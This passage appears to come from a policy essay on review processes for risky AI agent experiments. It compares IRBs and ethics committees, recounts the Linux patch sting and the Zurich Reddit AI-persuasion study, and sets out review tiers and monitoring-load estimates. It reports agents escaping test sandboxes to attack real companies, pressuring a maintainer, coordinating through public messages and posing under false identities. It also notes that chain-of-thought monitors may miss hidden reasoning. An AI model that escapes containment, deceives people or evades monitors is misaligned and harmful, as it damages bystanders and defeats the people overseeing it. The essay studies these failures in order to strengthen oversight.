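| Expedited | Minimal-risk work on a list that HHS publishes, and minor changes to approved studies | The chair or experienced members, who can approve a study but not reject it |
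| Full board | Everything else | A majority of the members present at a meeting |

The board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no ties to the institution. As on a biosafety committee, members with a conflict of interest can't take part in the review.

An IRB has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. University officials can block a study the IRB has approved, but they can't approve one it hasn't. The IRB can also suspend research that departs from its requirements or causes subjects unexpected serious harm. Researchers must get its approval before changing a study, except to remove an immediate danger to a subject. It normally reviews full-board studies again at least once a year.

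### When a private company is not bound

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It therefore usually doesn't apply to studies that companies fund themselves, although drug and device makers have to follow similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration. State and local laws can add other requirements.

Federal money also brings less research under review here than in biosafety, because it subjects only the funded study to the Common Rule, not all of an institution's similar research. A lab with a federal grant for one survey would not have to send its privately funded surveys or hacking tests to an IRB.

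### Why bystanders fall outside

Even if a lab followed the Common Rule voluntarily, the rule might not cover people whom its agents contact unexpectedly. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source project. The agent communicated with him, but nobody had planned the contact, and the testers wanted information about the models, not about him. If they had set out to learn how maintainers respond to such pressure, the maintainers would have been subjects, and a board would have had to approve the study first.

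Whether a review protects a person like the maintainer depends on what the researcher wants to know, even though the effect on that person could be the same in both cases.

Under the Common Rule, a researcher whose study starts without human subjects must get the review board's approval before adding them. This works when a person decides to add them, but an agent can contact a stranger during a run without anyone having proposed it.

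A few cases are borderline. In one of Anthropic's incidents, agents reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. If those rows identified people and researchers then analysed the transcripts, a lawyer might argue that the researchers were using identifiable private information. That argument seems weak, because the researchers were studying the agent.

Institutions need procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but the criteria for approving a study mention only risks to subjects. A board could bring up the danger to bystanders before a study begins, but the rule gives it no standard for deciding how much danger is acceptable.

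Consent wouldn't solve the problem either, since a lab can't ask everyone an escaped agent might reach. Most of the protection has to come from containment, which is the job of a biosafety committee.

### Flawed patches for Linux

It was already hard to tell research subjects from bystanders before agent experiments raised the problem. In August 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, University of Minnesota researchers Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu sent intentionally flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They wanted to show that an attacker could hide a security flaw in a small patch that appeared to fix something. They used anonymous email accounts and did not ask the maintainers' permission.

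The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the researchers' paper. Its program committee later counted five patches (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three contained bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those. Of the other two, one was valid and the researchers had sent the other by accident.

No review board saw the plan beforehand. The conference's four reviewers rated the paper among the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned an ethical concern, which nobody pursued. When the researchers tweeted their abstract in November 2020, several people objected, and the conference's chairs told them to consult the university's IRB.

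The IRB decided that this was not human-subjects research, so it had no jurisdiction and never had to judge whether the experiment was acceptable. The conference kept the paper in its programme.

The board's answer is defensible if the researchers were studying patches, but much less so if they were studying how maintainers judge patches. The program committee could not agree on this point. It was certain, however, that the researchers had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", a term from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research. It also found that they had given the board too little detail about the experiment.

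tytso (2021), in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, suggests a less innocent reason for the university to stand by the answer. The work had a federal grant, so admitting that it involved human subjects could have brought penalties. This is one annoyed commenter's theory, though federal funding would indeed have brought the study under the Common Rule if the board had decided the other way.

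In April 2021, Linux maintainers received a buggy patch from a different University of Minnesota project. They suspected that the university was still experimenting on them and banned all of it from contributing. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's finding that the suspicion was wrong and the patch came from another developer's experimental tool. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper before the program committee could vote on retracting it.

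People disagreed about who should have reviewed the study. Michael Oakes, who had led IRBs for 20 years and was about to take charge of research at Minnesota, told Times Higher Education that the university department should have done it (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021). He agreed that the researchers should have asked permission. His view is partly right, since many IRBs know little about computer security. But the department had not stopped this study, and colleagues who admire a clever attack may not think much about the volunteers who have to deal with it.

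The conference decided to rely less on IRBs and set up an ethics committee that can reject a paper whatever its technical merit, even if an IRB has approved the work. The committee sees a paper only after the experiment is over, so it can't prevent harm from that experiment, though it can withhold the reward of publication.

Other security conferences have also tightened their rules. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025 and rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. They interviewed 20 people in the field, and several feared that too many rules would lead authors to merely comply, by having a language model write the section. AI labs could easily have the same problem with risk assessments.

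### AI persuasion on Reddit

In the Zurich case, a committee saw the plan in advance and had doubts, but it could only advise. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that in April 2024 the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences was asked to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of the project's four studies would put AI agents into online forums.

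The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such recommendations are "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

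The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not tell the users or moderators about it, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the AI's false identities, which included a rape victim and a counsellor for abuse victims. A second AI guessed users' age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

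The researchers said they checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. A person therefore seems to have seen these false identities and allowed them, so the agent was not acting out of bounds. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values and that the researchers then went beyond what it had approved. A US board would have had to approve such a change.

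The Common Rule would also have treated the forum's users as subjects, because the researchers communicated with them and studied how they responded. The study couldn't have used the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, which excludes deception unless people agree to it in advance. A board would have had to decide whether to waive consent, which is allowed only if a study poses minimal risk, and that would be hard to show for a study with a fake trauma counsellor.

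After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator, but it said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Public anger then led the researchers to apologise and decide not to publish, Reddit to say it would make formal legal demands, and the committee to promise stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

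It is still unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university maintains that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. An AI lab could face a similar question when an outside partner runs a test that the lab helped design.

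Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) how she would have reviewed the study. She would have asked whether the risk was low, whether any other method could answer the question, whether the knowledge justified not asking for consent, and how the researchers would tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

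Hurst admitted that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. Reviewers of agent experiments will often be unable to predict what an agent will do, as the false murder tip showed. But the committee could have ruled out the therapist lie without predicting it, by forbidding the AI to claim any personal history.

Permission from moderators would also have addressed a harm that individual consent can miss. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the experiment's comments, argues that AI in online communities can damage the community as well as its members. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community.

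Researchers have studied AI persuasion in less intrusive ways. OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the same forum, so its models did not argue with anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) recruited people who knew they were in a study, after approval from ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a Research Assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also obtained consent, but had no IRB review because, by its account, it only used questionnaires and did not intervene on anyone. That description seems slightly odd, since a persuasion study tests whether people's views can be changed. In all these designs, people may respond differently because they know they are in a study or because there is no live conversation.

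The institute with the Research Assurance board also ran the hacking test that reached real people. It is unclear whether the board ever considered that test, which had no participants to protect.

### The review that Facebook built for itself

A company outside the Common Rule can create its own review, and Facebook's is the best-known example. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread from person to person. The results appeared in 2014 with outside co-authors, including one at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB had decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had conducted it and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to seek review from anyone else.

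Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way. In October 2014 it announced closer review of research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in their 2016 article *Evolving the IRB*. A manager who knows the research area screens each proposal and can approve a straightforward one. More sensitive proposals go to a group of employees from different parts of the company. The reviewers consider the study's benefits, its possible harms, whether it fits what people expect of Facebook, and how it protects their information.

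In one way, these criteria suit agent experiments better than the Common Rule does, because reviewers can ask about harmful effects without first deciding whether the person harmed is a human subject. But the manager who screens proposals may want the results, and the reviewers all work for the company. Facebook does not appear to have published how many proposals the group has refused or changed, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the review makes.

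### Do review boards work?

Review boards often disagree about the same study. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) followed one low-risk study through review at 43 US veterans' health centres. One site declared it exempt, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months.

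Some variation between boards is reasonable because local conditions differ, but it is hard to see how one study could be both exempt from review and too dangerous to allow. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most US studies that involve several institutions to use a single board. This avoids much duplicated work, but the decision may still depend on which board reviews the study.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether a review board would notice an obviously bad proposal. Its staff invented a company and proposed a study of a made-up gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. Two boards refused the study, but a third, the commercial company Coast IRB, approved it. Coast closed soon after the test became public.

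Three boards are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a dangerous study, and two of the three rejected this one. The bigger worry is that a sponsor that can pick its own board needs only one to approve. An AI lab that let researchers choose their own reviewer would have the same weakness.

A board also can't help if nobody consults it. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit-based studies examined mentioned a review board or something similar. Many may not have needed approval, because they only analysed public posts.

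The broadest complaint is that boards delay research without proof that they make it safer. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards do more harm than good, partly because useful studies start late or never start.

Defenders of the boards reply that the injuries boards prevent go unrecorded. A researcher who expects a stranger to read the plan may drop the worst idea before submitting it, and boards improve many more studies than they reject. Defenders also point to the Tuskegee study, which ended in 1972, before the current system existed. In that study, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

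This reply is convincing for dangerous medical trials, where preventing a single disaster could justify years of paperwork, but much weaker for surveys and studies of medical records, where there may be little harm to prevent. Institutions could test the value of review for low-risk studies by letting a random selection skip it, though they could hardly do the same with dangerous trials.

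## What would a workable review of agent experiments look like?

People have been designing review committees for AI research since at least 2019, and one organisation that tests agents has described how it handled the risks of its own runs. A lab could build a good process from these designs, although their creators had far fewer experiments in mind than a large lab now runs. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which plans a person should review.

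### Designs that already exist

Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed that each institution have a committee modelled on the IBC, with at least seven members, including somebody from outside. Jordan sorted AI systems into four risk groups, much as biologists sort organisms. A classroom demonstration on a computer with no network connection would be exempt. Researchers would only need to notify the committee of projects in group 1, but would need its approval for those in group 2. Projects in the higher groups would usually involve a national committee as well.

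The risk groups are outdated. They depend mostly on how much a system could interfere with people's abilities and welfare. Autocorrect is in group 2 because it may make people worse at writing, and it is hard to say where a hacking test belongs. Jordan would also exempt anyone who buys a commercial AI system to study its characteristics. Under that exemption, a university could apparently have run Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the false murder tip, on live websites without review. Tiers are still a sound idea, and Jordan's protocol form covers several things a reviewer of agents would need to know, such as network access, security measures and the researchers' conflicts of interest.

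*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before an AI institute there releases their grant. They write a short statement explaining the main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the design follows those principles. A panel of professors from fields as different as anthropology and medicine reads the statement and may discuss it with the researchers. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

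In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. In a survey, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are good evidence that researchers can tolerate such a review, but much weaker evidence that it makes research safer, because people who want grants have a reason to speak well of it and nobody measured whether the changes prevented any harm. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, later reported that the process had changed since 2020 and had met administrative challenges.

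The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. These are mainly concerns about what a finished system might do to society, whereas an agent can do damage within hours of an experiment starting.

The closest precedent comes from ARC Evals, now called METR, which in 2023 published the precautions it took while testing agents on realistic tasks. A person supervised every run and approved every action that involved web browsing. For other routine work, experimenters sometimes let an agent take several steps in a row. ARC Evals told them not to continue a run if the agent was about to interact with a person who had not consented, or to do anything unethical or illegal. When a test required contact with another person, as one on targeted phishing did, the experimenter played that person.

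That stopping rule would have covered both the Philadelphia tip line and the open-source maintainer whom agents pressured in the UK test. But it applied to only one set of experiments. In a better-known episode, a model dealt with an unsuspecting person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. ARC Evals pointed out that this was part of a separate experiment with different guidelines.

Close supervision also suited agents that were few and weak. ARC Evals judged that its agents could not get around the supervision or hide what they were doing, but warned that this might change. Supervising agents this closely would now take far more labour. If a person spent ten seconds approving each action, 500 runs of 1,000 actions each would take about 1,400 hours to approve.

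ARC Evals also had people check a draft of its research report for risks. Its best guess was that publishing more detail would reduce risk overall, but some of the reviewers had significant concerns, so it held back complete transcripts and other details. Publishing information about the tests did carry a risk. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early agent program, said a published description of them had inspired him. It is unusual for reviewers' doubts to prevail over an organisation's own judgment, especially when, as here, the reviewers have no formal veto.

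ARC Evals also appointed a committee to advise on its most dangerous activities, according to *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a page on the group's website. The committee could not block anything, but it could criticise the group's decisions in public.

Another suggestion is an IRB-like policy to protect the agents themselves, in case their welfare matters or people one day need a model to trust an offer they make it. A model might, for instance, have the right to refuse 1% of experiments. But a model with something to hide could refuse the tests most likely to expose it. Any review would benefit from having someone outside the experiment's team do the monitoring, because the team has a reason to overlook anything that would interrupt its work.

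### Starting a review

A lab first has to decide what triggers a review. A short list of the experiment's features is a better trigger than the model's capability or researchers' judgment. The list would include live internet access, reduced safeguards, offensive tasks, contact with people outside the lab, and any power of the agent to copy or change itself. Software can read several of these from a run's settings, so nobody has to remember to declare them. Labs already measure capability, but a trigger based on it would probably have missed the Haiku experiment. Relying on researchers' judgment takes no extra work, but it fails whenever a researcher is in a hurry or has overlooked the danger.

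Bernstein and colleagues chose funding as their point of control because it was one of the few points at which the university could require something of every researcher. They suggest that companies look for a similar point in how they allocate resources such as new staff. For agent experiments, the natural point is the software that starts a run. A lab could set it to block any run that uses an unfiltered model or a new network credential unless the researcher enters the number of an approved plan. This would also give the lab the list of approved experiments it needs to recognise unapproved ones.

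The next choice is between a full protocol and a single page. A full protocol may be worth the trouble for an experiment that will last years. But language models have made long forms easy to write, so reviewers can no longer take length as a sign that anybody thought about the risks. A page is enough if the researcher has to attach evidence. Stanford's statement is a good model because researchers have to connect each risk to something in the design. Next to "the agent might reach the internet", for example, the reviewer should find the result of a connection test.

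### Choosing the tier and the reviewer

Three tiers of review would probably be enough: an automated gate, one reviewer, and a committee. It makes more sense to assign experiments to tiers by what would happen if the containment failed, and whether the lab could undo it, than by counting risky features. Counting is the simplest method, but it ranks a hacking test in a sealed sandbox as more dangerous than a harmless-looking agent with a web browser.

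The committee would review experiments whose mistakes could directly affect people outside the lab, such as an unfiltered agent on the live internet or an agent that copies itself to new machines. A single reviewer would handle isolated experiments that would be dangerous if the isolation failed. Everything else would go through the gate. Software could propose the tier and a reviewer could raise it, but the researcher should not be able to lower it. A plan that uses a new model should go up a tier until the model's capabilities are known.

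A colleague from another research team would be a quick and knowledgeable reviewer, but might be lenient because they may soon need a favour in return. A security engineer is more likely to notice that a package service has an internet connection, but less likely to know how an agent behaves when its task is impossible. The best arrangement is probably a small group of dedicated reviewers who report to somebody outside research and can call in a security engineer.

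The reviewer also needs a veto. Advice can work when the adviser is free to complain in public, as ARC Evals' committee was, but an employee reviewing secret experiments doesn't have that freedom. Researchers should be able to appeal a veto. Jordan warns that review boards without a proper appeal process, or without enough resources, have led to frustration and deliberate rule-breaking. Appeals could go to the committee, as long as the researcher's own manager has no vote.

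### Running, changing and finishing the experiment

Approval should come with conditions. Most approvals will need several standard conditions, which are quick to write and which software can check, and perhaps one tailored to whatever is unusual about the plan. ARC Evals' stopping rule should be a standard condition for any agent that might reach a person, though a monitor would now have to apply it most of the time.

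The researcher, an on-call engineer, the reviewer and an automatic monitor should each be able to halt a run. A needless stop usually wastes some hours of computing, but failing to stop a run when necessary can cause another company to lose its data. Before a run restarts, the person who wants the results should have to explain what went wrong to a reviewer, who decides whether it may continue.

A fixed list should determine which changes to an approved plan need new approval. Requiring approval for every edit would delay researchers too often, and requiring it only for "significant" changes would leave them guessing what counts. The list would include the changes that should end approval for a self-modifying agent, such as a different model or a new credential, along with fewer filters, a new set of tasks, and more than twice the approved number of runs. The software that starts runs can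 compare the settings with the approved plan and block any run that doesn't match.

Approvals should expire as well, perhaps after a month. After its incident, AISI decided that testers must actively justify internet access instead of having it by default. If approvals expire, researchers have to justify them again even when nobody remembers to review them. Someone should also be responsible for suspending approvals for similar experiments when the lab learns of an incident at another lab.

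Finally, the researcher reports what happened, even if nothing went wrong. Requiring reports only when something goes wrong would save paperwork, but the lab wouldn't know how often things go right. For a routine experiment, a few lines are enough to give the number of runs, alerts and stops, and any departure from the plan. The number of runs matters most because without it nobody can calculate the rate of alerts or stops, and the next reviewer has to guess.

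### Five hundred runs of an unreleased model

Suppose a team plans 500 runs with the classifiers switched off to measure how well an unreleased model can break into computers. How many of the runs will go wrong?

Two organisations have published figures that a reviewer could start from, and they give wildly different answers.

| Basis for the estimate | Observed | Expected in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
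| Anthropic: runs that broke into real systems | 6 in 141,006 runs | 0.02 runs |
| AISI: runs with any unsanctioned action | 10 in 122 runs | 41 runs |
| AISI: unsanctioned actions | 19 in 122 runs | 78 actions |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 9 in 43 runs | 105 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | 1 in 35 runs | 14 runs |
| The other five models in AISI's test | 0 in 44 runs | 0 runs, though up to about 33 would fit the data |

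AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the test that targeted real people or organisations, including messages and failed attempts. The most serious attempts in AISI's 122 runs failed, so a search for successful break-ins alone might have found very little.

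The agents also had different opportunities. AISI's were all online and faced one difficult challenge, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible. Anthropic's total covers many evaluations, and most of its hacking tests are meant to be offline. A run in a properly sealed sandbox adds to the total but could not have attacked a real company. The fairest comparison would use only runs on machines that were accidentally online. If there were 1,000 of those, six bad runs would mean a rate of 0.6%, or three in 500.

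Dividing the number of bad runs by a large enough total can make almost any model look safe. In the January break-in, Anthropic had seven bad runs, and its wider search covered 481 million transcripts, including training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). At a rate of seven in 481 million, we would expect fewer than 0.00001 bad runs out of 500, but using the larger total doesn't make the model any less dangerous.

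Anthropic's wider search may have missed some bad runs. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan, about 2% of the total. A bad run without such signs would not have reached Claude, and Claude could have misjudged some that did. AISI had only 122 runs, so it could combine automated scanning with expert reading. But missed cases can't explain much of the gap. Even if Anthropic found only one in ten bad runs, we would expect 0.2 bad runs in this experiment after correcting for that, still far below 41.

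Neither rate transfers directly to the team's plan. AISI's rate is more relevant if the agents will be online, but it depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's is a rough guide to how often a large programme of mostly offline tests goes wrong. For a sandbox that is supposed to be sealed, the reviewer has to consider both the chance that the seal is broken and how the agents would behave if it is.

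Suppose an experiment has 500 runs, and there is a 1% chance that the test machines have a connection nobody knows about. If they do, 8.2% of the runs would go wrong, as in AISI's test. The expected number of bad runs is 0.41, but they would happen together because all the runs share the same machines. There is a 99% chance that nothing gets out and a 1% chance that about 41 runs go wrong. A connection test that catches nine in ten such faults would cut that 1% to about 0.1%, whereas using a model half as likely to misbehave would only halve the number of bad runs.

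The reviewer could therefore approve the plan, with the team's answers leading to conditions like these:

| What the team writes on the form | What the reviewer requires |
|---|---|
| The model is unreleased, with its classifiers off and its safety training intact | A new approval before anyone substitutes a helpful-only version |
| The sandbox can reach only the model | A connection test from every type of machine, on the day of the run |
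| No model has ever solved 40 of the tasks | A check that each has a solution, and a way for the agent to give up |
| The agents will work separately | No shared service on which they can leave files or messages |
| A monitor will read the agents' reasoning | A monitor that also sees actions and network traffic |
| Each run may last more than a day | A named person on every shift who can stop all 500 runs |

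The last condition matters because if one agent reaches a real system, the others in the batch can probably reach it the same way. The whole batch should therefore stop.

The reviewer should also ask the team to start with a small batch. If 8.2% of runs go wrong, the first 35 have about a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and about three would go wrong instead of 41. That assumes the monitor notices the failures and that runs don't affect one another. The second assumption didn't hold in AISI's test, where one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A clean first batch is also only modestly reassuring, because 35 runs would probably miss a problem that occurs once in a thousand.

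If the team wanted live internet access, the plan would go to the committee. Based on Mythos 5's record in AISI's test, the committee would have to expect about 105 bad runs. It should refuse unless the team could restrict the agents to a short list of sites and block all other access in real time.

### How much can people read?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts an agent-workday as eight hours. At the company's rate of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, agents in a lab with 1,000 researchers would work 24,800 hours a day. If a person could check ten hours of agent work in one hour, the lab would need 310 people to check it all, or nearly one for every three researchers. The 3.1 rate appears to cover the coding agents that researchers use, so big evaluations and training runs would add more.

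Reading a plan takes far less time than checking transcripts. The 500 runs in the example might take 5,000 to 17,000 agent-hours if they lasted as long as the runs in Anthropic's incidents. A person who checked ten agent-hours of transcripts per hour would need 500 to 1,700 hours, while a reviewer might need 45 minutes for the plan.

Assume that each of the 1,000 researchers starts two new agent experiments a week, which makes 2,000 plans. A reviewer spends 30 hours a week reading, so can handle 40 plans. A committee meets for two hours a week and gives each plan 15 minutes, so it can handle eight. The lab could divide the work like this:

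| Tier | Plans a week | Share | Human review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gate | 1,892 | 94.6% | 14 hours to check a random 1% |
| One reviewer | 100 | 5% | 75 hours |
| Committee | 8 | 0.4% | One two-hour meeting |

Three full-time reviewers could do this, not counting the committee's meeting. Sending every plan to a reviewer would take 50 people. A rich company could afford that, but the reviewers would spend almost all their time on harmless experiments and might well stop reading carefully. Sending every plan to the committee would take 500 hours of meetings a week.

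The guess of two experiments a week is the weakest assumption. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. If the true number were ten a week, the same staff could read only about 1% of the plans, and the lab would have to hire more reviewers or send riskier work through the gate. For now, the number of plans is probably growing more slowly than agent-hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so people presumably still devise most experiments. That will change if agents begin to propose and launch experiments themselves, and a lab might then have to limit how many each agent can start in a day.

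Nearly 95% of plans go through the gate, so it needs to rely on facts that the agent can't influence. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers chain-of-thought monitoring less and less reliable, partly because models can now complete some complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. The gate should check network settings, credentials and filters, and leave the monitors to assess the agent's account of itself.

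If 1% of the gated plans belonged in a higher tier, that would be about 19 a week, and a random check of 1% of the gated plans would find roughly one every five weeks. That is too slow to protect anyone from those experiments, but fast enough to show within a few months that the gate needs fixing.

### Objections

Researchers will complain about delay, and some of them will be right. If single reviewers answer within one working day and the committee within five, the average delay across all 2,000 plans is only about 34 minutes. But the team that tests hacking ability would wait almost every time, while a team that tunes a chatbot's tone would hardly notice the system. The lab can reduce the burden by approving a whole series of similar tests at once, with the same sandbox and conditions, so that the team returns only when something on the list of changes comes up. Even so, a researcher with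 a new idea at six in the evening will have to wait until morning. That delay seems reasonable only for experiments that could reach another company's servers, so the gate has to handle most of the plans.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Bernstein and colleagues warn that organisations tend to respond to regulation with compliance, which may end up being only for show. They valued being free of IRB rules because they could change their process as they learned. A lab has the same freedom. It can delete any question that has never changed a decision. It can also submit fake bad plans, such as one with an open internet connection, to see whether reviewers catch them. Completed forms would not reveal this. Government investigators tested three IRBs with fake plans in 2009.

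Planted plans will not help much if reviewers notice a problem but approve the experiment anyway because they work for the company that wants the result. Jordan lists capture by powerful interests and the stacking of committees among the known failures of review boards. It would help a little if reviewers reported to the safety committee of the company's board instead of the head of research, and if they served fixed terms that managers couldn't cut short. An outsider on the review committee would help more, but few outsiders could attend every week, and the lab would choose them.

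Outside auditors could instead read a random sample of past decisions, including refusals and appeals. They wouldn't have to work quickly, and they could check whether approvals became easier to get before a product launch. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. That would give the auditors some protection from the lab's displeasure, provided the lab didn't pick and pay them. Until then, a review inside a lab will be much better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure from the lab's leaders.

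Safety researchers have particular reason to worry about review because their plans look alarming on paper. They remove filters, provoke models into misbehaving and build tests that tempt an agent to escape. A product team may give the same model access to thousands of employees' files and describe this as routine. A nervous reviewer could therefore block safety research while approving product work that creates the dangers this research is meant to find.

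A good trigger for review reduces this problem because it also applies to product teams, and an agent with broad access to company systems should not get through review just because its purpose is boring. The reviewer should also consider what the lab would fail to learn without the experiment. ARC Evals set itself a similar standard, which required the risks of its work to be small compared with those imposed by AI developers, and the benefits to be in proportion to the risks. A lab can't use the comparison with developers because it is one, but it can still weigh the benefits against the risks.

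Some evidence suggests that caution doesn't have to slow safety work first. After OpenAI restricted its research systems on 20 July, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models over the next two and a half weeks went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. But this was an emergency that had the whole company's attention. In an ordinary month, a safety team might need a reserved share of the reviewers' time to get the same priority.

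The last worry is that work will simply move elsewhere, and OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence of this. In the week after it put extra restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. Some researchers also told OpenAI they had found other uses for the computing power they could no longer use for restricted work.

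A sensible reviewer may want this. If researchers can answer a question with a weaker and better-understood model, they should, and the restriction gave them a reason to try. Switching models becomes a problem when the substitute is just as risky but falls outside the rule. For example, a rule that named only OpenAI's flagship would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. A trigger based on what the agent can do and reach would still apply when researchers switched models.

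A workable review would also have to cover outside partners, who run many of the riskiest tests. A lab can write the same conditions into the contract before it hands over an unreleased model. It can do much less about a researcher who leaves for a competitor with looser rules, or about a competitor that gains a few weeks by having no review.
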